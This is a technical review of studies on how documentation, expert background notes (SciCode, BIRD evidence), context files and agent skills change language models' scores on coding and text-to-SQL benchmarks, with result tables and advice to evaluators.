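Wang and colleagues also tried retrieving worked examples instead of documentation. GPT-4o scored 56.1% on DS-1000 and 91.10% on the truck tasks, higher than with documentation on both. Examples show how to convert a signal's values as well as how to read it. They can also nearly contain the solution when tasks resemble one another, as the truck tasks do.

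A model given documentation may still rely on what it learned in training. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries released after December 2023, too late for most of the models to have learned them. When the prompt contained only a short note about the change, about a quarter of the answers did not use the new interface at all. Of those that did, 42.55% ran without an error. Adding the full documentation raised this to 66.36%, and asking the model to check its reasoning or its answer added about another 11 points. Running without an error is a lower standard than passing tests, and the models were older ones.

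In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 356 tasks for two recent libraries and gave four models the specification of every function the solution needed. Pass@1 rose by 5 to 21 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four, went from 29.95% to 39.04% on one library and from 27.22% to 37.87% on the other.

In one failure, the prompt specified that at least one input to a multiplication function must be an array of the library's own type, and it also described the function that converts inputs to that type. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B had every fact it needed but did not combine these two. It skipped the conversion and got an error. *Learning from Execution* (2026) similarly argues that using private libraries requires knowledge of how functions work together and what restrictions apply to them, and it proposes collecting such lessons from programs the model has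 already run.

### Rare languages and specialized chips

A new programming language is a harder test of documentation than a new library, because the model may be unable to write even a loop. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Cangjie, a language Huawei released in June 2024. They translated 155 short Python exercises into Cangjie and tested each model without documentation, with one documentation search, with up to five searches, and as an agent that could read the documentation and run code.

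| Model | No documentation | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.23% | 40.00% | 47.10% | 63.23% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.74% | 46.45% | 52.90% | 73.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.16% | 59.35% | 65.81% | 81.94% |

One search added 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 37 and 39 for the other two models. Claude had less room to improve, but this explains only part of the difference, because the search also fixed a smaller share of the tasks it had failed, a net 26% compared with 42% for Qwen3-Max. Claude had apparently learned some Cangjie already, and the tasks it failed without the search may have been the harder ones.

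The agent's advantage came from documentation and code execution together. When Shen and colleagues stopped Qwen3-Max from running code, its score fell from 73.55% to 53.55%, about what it had scored with five searches. Removing its main documentation search instead caused the same drop. In a separate set of tasks, a single search helped none of the three models repair broken Cangjie programs, which already showed the models what valid Cangjie looks like.

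Documentation did much less for harder problems. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested GPT-4o and three other models on Gleam and MoonBit, two recent languages with little public code. On hard problems, retrieved documentation raised GPT-4o's score from 0.97% to 2.16% in Gleam and from 0.88% to 6.12% in MoonBit. Five code examples worked better than documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because examples show a language's grammar more directly. The models also received the documentation as summaries written by GPT-4o-mini, which may have left out details. Training an open model on the available code worked much better, raising its score on hard problems to 26% in Gleam and 33% in MoonBit.

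The most extreme results come from esoteric languages, which are designed to be difficult. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) put each language's full documentation in the prompt and asked for solutions to 80 problems that the best models solve perfectly in Python. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of them in Brainfuck, and no model exceeded 6.2% in any of the five languages. Five rounds of feedback from running the code raised the best result to 11.2%. The study did not test models without the documentation, so these results don't measure how much it helped.

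The low scores were a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 could do with better tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, ran it as an agent with unlimited code execution and three submissions per problem. It solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems, mainly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When the researchers banned this technique, it still solved 29 of the 80 problems, compared with 2 in the earlier test.

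Weaker agents did not benefit from a written description of the technique. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When Sharma and colleagues added a small library of Python helper code, Sonnet solved 64. The description was advice rather than API documentation, but the result suggests that an agent can read about a method and still be unable to build what it requires.

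Kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on AI chips, combine several of these difficulties. According to *AscendCraft* (2026), far less public code exists for neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed for AI, than for graphics chips. NPU kernels must also follow strict rules about how data sits in memory and how the chip's units synchronize. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) lists material that could help, including Nvidia's programming guide, instruction reference and tuning guides.

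It is harder to tell whether API documentation raises scores by itself. *Beyond Experience* (2026) describes a system for generating NPU kernels that draws on platform documentation and examples for what functions do, common code patterns and build rules. A score from a system like this combines the effects of both. To isolate the effect of the documentation, an evaluator would have to remove it and keep the examples, the compiler and the number of attempts the same.

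### Whether the gains have shrunk

For popular libraries, the gain from documentation had almost disappeared with GPT-4o. For unfamiliar languages, it was still large in late 2025, when Qwen3-Max gained 39 points on Cangjie from one search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less because it already knew some of the language. The gain seems to depend more on what a model has learned than on how recent it is.

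A test of unfamiliar APIs goes out of date as models learn those APIs in training. Cangjie was a reasonable choice in 2024, but with a model trained on more Cangjie code, the test would measure memory. All the models in these studies now have stronger successors. The experiments with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 varied tools and advice, not documentation, so they don't show how much a manual would help agents that can work out a language by running code.

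### Choosing by how familiar the API is

Before choosing what to supply, the evaluator should find out how well each model can already use the library. A quick way is to request a few dozen calls without documentation and check them against stubs. The library's release date is a weaker guide, because a model's training data may contain very little code for an old library that few people use.

If the model already writes nearly all the calls correctly, documentation can improve its results only slightly, while a wrong page can make them much worse. The evaluator should leave documentation out or paste in only the target documentation. When the product under test has to search, fetching pages only when needed is safer than always fetching them.

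When the model knows the library but confuses its versions, the prompt should contain the specification for the exact version and a note on what changed, since the note alone is often not enough. If the claim is about how an agent performs in use, the agent should also be able to run its code.

For a rare, new or private API in a familiar language, the evaluator should supply at least the specification, plus any rules about how functions fit together, such as required conversions, and worked examples if they do not give away the solutions. Running the test once with the target documentation and once with the real search is most worthwhile here, because the possible gain is large and a poor search can hide much of it.

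An evaluator testing a model on an unfamiliar language should supply a guide to the language's syntax, some complete programs and a way to run code. For kernels, the evaluator should also supply the chip's rules on memory and timing. If a model fails after one attempt with only a manual in its prompt, the evaluator can report that result but should not conclude that the model cannot program in the language.

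## Supplying expert background written for each task

A manual covers a whole library, so the model or a search program still has to find the relevant part. Some benchmarks instead include short notes with their tasks, in which an expert explains what the solver needs to know. This makes it easy to test models with and without the notes. Two widely used examples are SciCode, in which scientists explain the theory behind a piece of research code, and BIRD, in which a sentence explains how the words of a question correspond to the contents of a database.

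### SciCode and its optional background

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) contains 80 problems from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Most came from scripts that scientists wrote for their own research and seldom published, so models' training data probably contained little of this code. Each problem is divided into steps, typically three and at most 15. The model writes one Python function for each step, and later functions may call earlier ones. In a problem about neutron stars, early functions convert pressure into density, and later functions use them to calculate the star's structure.

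For each step, the model receives a description, the first line of the function and a list of its inputs and outputs. The evaluator can add the background, which the scientists wrote wherever they thought a step needed it. For the neutron star, the background now includes an equation for how the mass m inside a radius r grows with r:

dm/dr = 4πr²μ

where μ is the density at that radius. Without the note, the model has to remember the equation or derive it from the surface area of a sphere.

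The tests compare each function's output with reference values. Some also check that the code reproduces a known scientific result, such as the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet loses its magnetization. A problem counts as solved only if every step is correct, so one wrong function out of 15 fails the whole problem.

Tian and colleagues give the model no background in their standard run and have it build on its own earlier functions, because this is closest to how a scientist would use a model. Inspect Evals' *SciCode*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, also leaves out the background unless the evaluator switches it on.

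Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of the ten models in the first version of the study. Without background, it solved 26.0% of the steps and three of the 65 test problems (4.6%). With background, it solved 35.4% of the steps and eight problems (12.3%). GPT-4o went from one problem to six. All ten models improved on both measures, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the models lacked knowledge and reasoning ability in these fields.

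In the run without background notes, the prompt instead included an instruction for the model to recall useful knowledge itself. If that instruction helped, the notes helped slightly more than the difference between the scores suggests.

### Errors in the tasks and in the notes

By mid-2026, the strongest models all scored close to 60% on SciCode's steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than its predecessor. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) attributed this plateau mainly to flaws in the benchmark. Specialists worked through the science of all 65 test problems again and found 263 defects. They dropped one problem because its statement did not specify a unique answer, then corrected and classified the other 262 defects. Of these, 192 defects across 58 of the 64 remaining problems could make the tests reject correct code.

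In the largest group, with 77 defects, the prompt did not specify a convention that the reference solution had already chosen. For example, one quantum-information problem did not specify whether to number the parts of a system from 0 or from 1. This is a missing specification rather than missing knowledge. Another 33 defects were errors in the reference answers, formulas or labels. A further 22 involved random numbers, often in tests that a program could pass only by drawing them in the same order as the reference solution.

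Hu and colleagues then gave twelve models the background and ran them on both the original and the corrected benchmark. The models solved 9–27% of whole problems on the original and 69–92% on the corrected version. For individual steps, the range rose from 45–60% to 84–98%. The models had been much better at scientific programming than the original scores suggested.

Part of this rise came from fairer grading and part from clearer prompts. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues applied the corrected tests to some of the models' old answers. GPT-5.5's old answers passed 160 of 287 steps under the original tests and 200 under the corrected ones. Its new answers to the corrected prompts passed 273. Apart from random variation between runs, the additional 73 steps came from the corrected prompts. Removing all the background from the corrected benchmark lowered GPT-5.5's score by only 36 steps.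 The comparison is rough, because the corrected prompts also include repairs to the notes, but it suggests that stating the task properly mattered more than explaining the science.

Errors in the notes distort the measured gain in both directions, and the 2024 gains include both effects. The neutron-star note originally had r³ where the reference solution used r², so a model that copied the note would fail a step that it might have passed from memory. This error makes background look less useful than it is. In a problem about light beams, a note had −2 where the correct formula has +2, and the reference answers contained the same error. A model with the right physics failed, while one that copied the note could pass, which makes background look more useful than it is.

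Checking the note against the reference solution would have caught the neutron-star error but not the light-beam error, because there the note and the solution agreed. Anyone who writes such notes should therefore have a second specialist derive the answer independently.

### Scores with and without background after the corrections

Hu and colleagues tested five models on the corrected benchmark in both conditions.

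| Model | Steps, without background | Steps, with | Whole problems, without background | Whole problems, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 95.1% | 65.6% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.9% | 92.3% | 57.8% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.5% | 97.2% | 51.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 68.1% | 90.2% | 46.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 62.8% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 68.8% |

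Removing the background lowered scores by 10 to 22 points on steps and 20 to 36 points on whole problems, and changed the ranking of some models. The DeepSeek figures are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, so small differences between models mean little.

Removing the background lowers the problem score more than the step score, because a single failed step fails the whole problem. Without background, GPT-5.5 failed 36 more of the 287 steps (12.5%) and 16 more of the 64 problems (25%). Failing one step of a problem it would otherwise have solved lowers a model's step score by about 0.35 points and its problem score by about 1.6.

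A simple formula shows when the difference becomes large. If a problem has n steps and the model passes each with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem with probability pⁿ. For a four-step problem, GPT-5.5's step scores would give

with background: 0.951⁴ ≈ 0.82
without background: 0.826⁴ ≈ 0.47

This is a loss of 35 points, compared with 25 in the experiment. The real loss is probably smaller, because a model that misunderstands a problem tends to fail several of its steps, and those failures together count as only one failed problem.

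The formula also helps explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more on steps (9.4 points) than on whole problems (7.7 points) in 2024. When p is low, pⁿ stays close to zero even if p rises. The slope of p⁴ is 4p³, which is greater than 1 only when p is above about 0.63. How much the same notes appear to help can therefore depend on the measure and on how good the model already is. The SciCode chart published by the research organization Epoch AI uses the share of steps solved, the measure on which background now makes the smaller difference.

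Some of the loss without background may still come from missing specifications. One problem requires a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. For a square matrix, the last stage of the method only flips some signs, so a program can validly omit it, but the test accepts only code that includes it. Hu and colleagues added this rule to the problem, but their log lists the correction under the background fields. A model tested without background may therefore never receive the rule, and its failure would look like a lack of knowledge. The log lists a similar correction to a genetics problem, about which logarithm a formula uses. Putting such rules in the task statement would give a cleaner measure of what the background contributes.

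### What the background supplied

To find out why the models needed the notes, Hu and colleagues took Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and examined 31 steps that two or all three of them got wrong without background and right with it. They compared each model's two answers, reproduced the calculations and traced later failures back to the step where they began. They found four recurring causes among the failures they attribute to the models, and they illustrate each cause with one problem.

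In problem 32, the models failed to put a derivation together. Lasers hold an array of tiny particles in place, and light that scatters between the particles makes them affect one another. Each particle vibrates like a mass on a spring, with the frequency

Ω = √((k + b) / m)

where k is the stiffness of its own laser trap, b is the stiffness that the other particles add, and m is its mass. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.8 left out k, GPT-5.5 left out the frequency shift due to b, and Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled k. Since each model made a different mistake, no single missing fact explains all three failures. The models apparently knew most of the ingredients but could not reliably assemble them.

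This example also shows how hard it is to separate background from specification. In their audit, Hu and colleagues list the missing formula for k as an unspecified convention in the original problem, but when they analyze the models, they treat it as part of a derivation that a capable model should be able to rebuild.

The models in problem 54 already had the information they needed. The problem uses SUPG, a standard finite-element method for simulating how a flow carries heat or a dissolved substance. The task statement gives an unusual version of the equations, and all three models replaced it with the textbook version without mentioning the change. The background repeats the stated equations at the point where the model has to program them, which kept the models from switching to the textbook version. GPT-4o-mini made a similar mistake when it used an old seaborn parameter despite the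 version number in its prompt. An evaluator could test whether the models needed only a reminder of the task, rather than an explanation of the science, by repeating the equations in the bare prompt with no other background.

Problem 69 comes closest to a case where the models simply lacked a fact. In it, light bounces straight back from a layered material. The models took the momentum transfer to be k, the momentum of the incoming light. The correct value is 2k, because the light leaves with almost the same momentum in the opposite direction. Even here, a model could have worked out the value from basic physics, so a hint to check the momentum transfer might have been enough.

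Problem 79 is about a method for keeping a simulated system at a constant temperature, and the models' errors on it were bookkeeping slips. They divided the calculation into the right sequence of operations, but halved a time step that was already a half-step, or reused forces that they should have recalculated. The background gave them a procedure to check their code against. An agent that could run its code on a simple case might have caught the same slips without it.

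Only problem 69 clearly involves a scientific fact that the models got wrong. The other three involve reasoning, following the stated task and programming carefully. Hu and colleagues do not report how many of the 31 steps belong to each cause, so these examples don't show how much of the loss reflects missing knowledge.

They note that the two DeepSeek models lost 21 to 22 points on steps, compared with 10 to 17 for the other three, and regard this as consistent with gaps in knowledge rather than noise. Noise is indeed an unlikely explanation, but a weaker model would also be worse at derivations and bookkeeping, so its larger loss does not show that it mainly lacked facts. An evaluator could learn more by dividing each note into facts, derivation and procedure, and adding these parts to the prompt one at a time.

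### Evidence sentences in BIRD

BIRD tests whether a model can turn a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, collected 12,751 questions about 95 databases, in fields from health care to sports. Most questions come with a short note called evidence. One example, slightly reworded, concerns hematocrit, the share of blood that consists of red cells:

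```
Question:  Which patients had a hematocrit above the normal range in
           at least two laboratory tests? Give their ID and age.
Evidence:  "Above the normal range" means HCT >= 52.
```

Without the evidence, the model has to work out that the column `HCT` holds the hematocrit and find the upper limit of the normal range.

Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of evidence. Domain knowledge includes facts such as this upper limit. Synonym knowledge links different words for the same thing, such as "women" and "female". Value illustrations explain how a database codes its entries, for example that `pos = C` means "center" in a basketball database. Numeric reasoning covers formulas, such as the one for a percentage. About 70% of the questions need a value illustration, and 7% to 25% need each of the other kinds.

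A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. On the test set, evidence raised GPT-4's score from 34.88% to 54.89% and ChatGPT's from 26.77% to 39.30%. Every model gained. The human participants, whom BIRD's leaderboard describes as data engineers and database students, improved from 72.37% to 92.96%, slightly more than GPT-4 did. Even competent people therefore lacked some of the information in the evidence, probably because much of it concerns how one particular database stores its entries or what the writer of a question meant.

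Evidence helped ChatGPT somewhat less when Li and colleagues also used a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step. On the development set, a separate group of questions, this prompt raised ChatGPT's score without evidence from 24.05% to 25.88% but lowered its score with evidence from 37.22% to 36.64%. Evidence still added almost 11 points with this prompt, compared with 13 without it.

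Li and colleagues suspect that the model's own reasoning does not combine well with outside knowledge. The support for this is weak. When the prompt included evidence, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score by about nine questions out of 1,534, but it slightly raised the score on the test set.

Their analysis of 500 wrong answers from ChatGPT found that it had misunderstood the evidence in 17.6% of them. In one case, it copied the expression `DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent))` from the evidence into its query. Formulas in the evidence are written in a special notation that is not valid SQL but looks enough like it to mislead a model. Writing them in ordinary words or working SQL would have avoided the confusion.

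### Whether the user would have the evidence

Text-to-SQL systems are meant to let people query a database without knowing how it works. *SEED* (Yun and Lee, 2025) argues that BIRD's evidence conflicts with this purpose, because users would have to be able to explain the relevant columns and codes. A person who can write `HCT >= 52` already knows much of what the system is supposed to work out. When Yun and Lee checked the top 30 entries on BIRD's leaderboard, all of them used the evidence except one unpublished system. The leaderboard marks entries that use it in a column headed "Oracle Knowledge".

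Yun and Lee also argue that most of the evidence is not really external knowledge. Only numeric reasoning, one of Li and colleagues' four kinds, has to come from outside. A system can find the rest in the names of tables and columns, in the description files that come with each database, or in the data. For example, the description file for the laboratory table gives the normal hematocrit range as 29 to 52, and a system can learn how a database records women by listing the values in its gender column.

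They tested this argument by building SEED, a program that writes the evidence automatically:

1. A language model picks out the words in the question that may refer to columns or values.
2. The program runs small queries to see what the database contains. If the question mentions "Fremont", for example, these can show whether Fremont is a county, a district or a city.
3. A language model writes the evidence from the query results and the database's structure, using five questions from BIRD's training set as examples.

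Yun and Lee then ran several text-to-SQL systems on the development set with no evidence, with BIRD's evidence and with SEED's. The table shows four of the six setups, with the GPT-4o version of SEED.

| System | No evidence | BIRD's evidence | SEED's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS with GPT-4o-mini | 54.69% | 63.04% | 56.26% |
| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | 54.50% | 65.78% | 58.28% |
| CodeS-15B | 44.39% | 55.35% | 56.78% |
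| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | 35.46% | 56.32% | 51.63% |

All six setups scored 8 to 21 points lower without evidence. The results for CodeS and DAIL-SQL support Yun and Lee's argument. CodeS, a small model trained to write SQL, did better with SEED's evidence than with BIRD's, and DAIL-SQL recovered 16 of the 21 points it had lost when given SEED's evidence.

CHESS and RSL-SQL recovered much less. CHESS already searches the database for relevant values and descriptions, so SEED may have added little new information. CHESS's remaining gain from BIRD's evidence could then come from information that no search would find, such as how the author interpreted an ambiguous question. The people who wrote the reference queries also recorded the evidence, so the evidence can reflect their choices.

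Yun and Lee suggest instead that the prompts in newer systems such as CHESS fit the format of BIRD's evidence. A second version of SEED, which uses DeepSeek-R1, often added instructions for joining tables, which BIRD's evidence usually lacks. When Yun and Lee removed these instructions, CHESS's score rose from 54.11% to 55.48%, while that of CodeS fell from 57.69% to 56.39%. Format therefore seems to matter, but each change is only about 20 questions. Even with the instructions removed, CHESS scored more than seven points lower with SEED's evidence than with BIRD's.

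Yun and Lee found that BIRD's evidence was missing for 148 of the 1,534 development questions and faulty for another 105. In one case the evidence gave a card's status as `'restricted'`, but the database spells it `'Restricted'`, so the query found nothing. Correcting the faulty evidence raised CodeS-15B's score on those 105 questions from 44.76% to 54.29%, which adds less than one percentage point to its score on the whole development set.

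A score with evidence therefore measures how well a model writes SQL after someone has explained the question in the database's terms. It is useful for comparing SQL skill but overestimates how well the system will serve an ordinary employee. Scores without evidence are closer to real use, though the 2025 results come from systems built on GPT-4o or older and smaller models, so current systems may do considerably better.

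A test that gives a system only the question and the column names would also be unrealistic, because an analyst can read the description files and look at the data. To predict how a system will perform, a company should give it the same access and any glossary its employees use. The glossary matters most for formulas, such as the company's formula for profit, because the database may not contain them.

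## Supplying framework conventions and procedures to coding agents

In SciCode and BIRD, the notes were part of the prompt, and the model wrote its answer from them. A coding agent works inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, tests and documentation, where it can open files, run commands and correct its own mistakes. Developers pass knowledge to agents through context files and skills. Skills raised scores by an average of almost 17 points in one large 2026 benchmark, but another benchmark of skills and a study of context files found almost no gain.

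### How context files and skills reach an agent

A context file is a text file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, at the top level of a repository. It typically describes the layout of the code, the commands for building and testing it, and the style that contributors should follow. The harness puts the whole file into the model's context at the start of a session, whatever the task is. More than 60,000 open-source repositories have one. Many harnesses have a command that tells the agent to write the file.

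A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and a set of instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill in stages. At first the agent sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills. It reads the instructions once it decides a skill fits the task, and opens the other files as needed. A skill therefore takes up little space in the prompt until the agent uses it, but the agent can overlook it.

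In a repository for drawing charts, the two might look like this:

```
charts/
    AGENTS.md                   loaded in every session
        Use seaborn 0.13.0. Treat deprecated parameters as errors.
    skills/density-plots/
        SKILL.md                loaded if the agent chooses it
            description: How to pick a bandwidth for violin plots
            instructions: ...
        scripts/compare_bandwidths.py
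    plots/
    tests/
```

An agent may gain less from this material than a model that answers in one attempt. In the seaborn task, an agent could correct its mistake from the error message or copy `bw_adjust` from a recent chart in the `plots` folder. The context file would then save the agent a step without changing the result. The file can also add steps, because the agent may follow instructions the task did not need.

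### The AGENTS.md study

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, is the largest test of context files. The researchers found 12 Python repositories, mostly little known, whose developers had written context files for their own use, and turned 138 past changes to the code into tasks. In each task, an agent gets the repository as it was before the change and a description of the bug or missing feature, and its code has to pass hidden tests. The researchers also used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a widely used benchmark built from popular Python repositories, none of which had a context file written by developers.

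Each of four agents attempted every task once without a context file and once with a file it had generated using its harness's command. For the 138 new tasks, each agent also attempted them once with the developers' file. The table gives the pass rates on those 138 tasks.

| Agent | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
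| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Generated files lowered the pass rate by an average of 2 points on these tasks and 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant. For the developers' files (p = 0.21), a rough calculation from the p-value puts the true effect between a loss of one point and a gain of six, which rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038).

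The files had a clearer effect on cost. Generated files raised the cost of running the model by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. The agents were following instructions when they ran more tests, searched more files and did more reasoning. When a context file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when no file mentioned it.

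Most of the context files also contained an overview of the repository, meant to help an agent find the right code quickly. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first touched a file that the real fix had changed. The overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent. GPT-5.1 mini needed significantly more steps, partly because it kept looking for and rereading a context file that was already in its prompt.

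Another experiment supports the idea that agents gain little from context files because they can find the same information elsewhere. Gloaguen and colleagues generated the context files and then deleted all other documentation from the repositories, including README files and example code. The generated files then improved performance by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. The experiment left out Claude Code because of its cost.

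### Delivering the same knowledge in different ways

An agent might ignore a long file at the start of its prompt but make good use of a short document that it opens when needed. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested this in July 2026 with newer models, running Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. Each agent worked three times under each of three conditions: with no context file, with the full file in its prompt, and with a folder of documents on separate topics that it could open as needed.

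Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without context and 55.6% with either the full file or the folder. Codex solved 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the full file and 52.9% with the folder. On most tasks an agent either always succeeded or always failed, so only a few tasks could show any effect. Khatri calculates that an experiment of this size would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. These results alone could not establish that context files do nothing. They are useful mainly because they agree with the larger study and because Khatri investigated why the agents failed.

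Khatri examined the attempts that came closest to passing. In one, the agent had to make a program renew its login token before the token expired, but it wrote code that reacted only after a request failed. In another, it built a complete compiler optimization but introduced a bug. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the repository. The login example supports this less clearly than the compiler bug does, since a sentence in the task description asking for renewal in advance might have been enough.

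The context file did change how one agent worked. The file for the compiler project warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt, compared with 2.44 times when the file was in its prompt and 1.67 times when it could open the documents. With the warning, it also finished about 24% sooner. These results come from a handful of tasks, and Codex showed no such change, but the effect is plausible because an agent without the warning could only learn how slow the tests were by running them.

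### Learning a new framework

Python projects on GitHub suit existing models well, so missing knowledge may rarely limit agents there. It should matter more for the software frameworks in *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in or after March 2024 in fields such as reinforcement learning and model optimization. *KOCO-BENCH* collects the documentation, source code and usage examples for each framework. Its coding tasks require writing 131 functions from real projects built on these frameworks.

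| System | What it could use | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Function description and first line | 7.5% |
| The same model with retrieval | Also excerpts from the framework and the project | 7.4% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Function description, after training on the framework's files | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Function description and first line | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands | All framework files, the project and tools | 17.5% |
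| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent | All framework files, the project and tools | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | All framework files, the project and tools | 34.2% |

Retrieval and fine-tuning made almost no difference to the small Qwen model's code generation. A better search program raised the retrieval result to 8.8%, and fine-tuning on pairs of requirements and code reached 8.9%. But on multiple-choice questions about other new frameworks, retrieval raised the same model's accuracy from 19.6% to 30.3%. The model could use the excerpts to pick an answer but apparently not to write a working function. It is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how current models would use the same excerpts.

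Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.1% on its own and 34.2% in Claude Code, but this difference does not isolate the effect of the documentation, because other conditions also changed. On its own, the model saw neither the framework nor the project that the function belonged to, and it had one attempt. In Claude Code it could read both, run code and revise its answer, and it used about 620,000 tokens per task instead of 1,760. To find out what the documentation contributed, an evaluator would have to run Claude Code again with the project but without the framework's files.

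The three agent scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are closer to a fair comparison, because the model and the material were the same. The harness alone made the difference between 17.5% and 34.2%. Nearly half of Claude Code's average comes from one field, software for retrieval systems, where it solved 62.5% of the functions. Every model without an agent harness scored zero there because none called the framework's functions correctly. With the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, OpenHands and SWE-Agent scored slightly below the model on its own, even with access to all the documentation, because the agents got stuck in search loops or lost track of the task.

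### SkillsBench

The most favorable results come from skills, which are much narrower than a framework's full documentation. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, ranging from office work to cybersecurity. Li and colleagues estimate that most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. Each task comes with one or more skills written by people. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task in each condition.

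The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average normalized gain was 25.5%, meaning that skills closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

The benefit varied by field. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, software engineering tasks 11.6 and mathematics tasks 9.7. Li and colleagues suggest that models saw much more about programming than about specialized scientific procedures in training. In one task, the agent has to use measurements of US rivers to identify places at risk of flooding. Without the skill, agents tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only 1.9% of attempts passed. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the skill, which names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gives the function calls for fitting it. An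 agent cannot discover the standard method by running its own code, because the wrong distribution still produces a number without any error.

Some of the gain may come from specifying the task more fully rather than from supplying domain knowledge. Li and colleagues report that skills help most when success depends on concrete procedures and details that the tests check, and they list exact file formats among the features of the most successful skills. To guard against missing specifications, the benchmark's rules require that a knowledgeable person could solve each task from the instructions alone.

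### The same model in different harnesses

Three of the models ran in two harnesses each, OpenHands and one made by the model's developer. The table's last column gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or used a skill supplied with the task.

| Model | Harness | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Used a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99.2% |
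| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54.0% |

For Gemini, the difference seems to come from whether the agent opened the skill. In OpenHands, it opened the skill in just over half the runs and passed 68.7% of those. This implies a pass rate of about 34% in the rest, almost exactly its score without skills. The comparison is imperfect because Gemini may have opened skills more often on tasks it could solve anyway.

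The same explanation does not fit Claude Opus 4.7, which used skills slightly more often in OpenHands but gained seven points less there. The difference must have arisen after the skill was loaded, perhaps from how the harness runs scripts or how long it keeps the instructions in context. Evaluators who report a gain from skills should therefore name the harness and report how often the agent used the skills.

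Cheng and colleagues found the same dependence at the level of single tasks. They reran SkillsBench with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some of the nine combinations and hurt others. One reason, according to the run records, is that a procedure a strong agent carries out easily can hinder an agent that struggles to implement or adapt it.

### Why short skills did better than exhaustive ones

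In SkillsBench, tasks gained 19.0 points with the shortest skills, 21.5 with skills of standard length, 14.5 with detailed skills and 0.7 with the longest. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while those with four or more gained 10.1.

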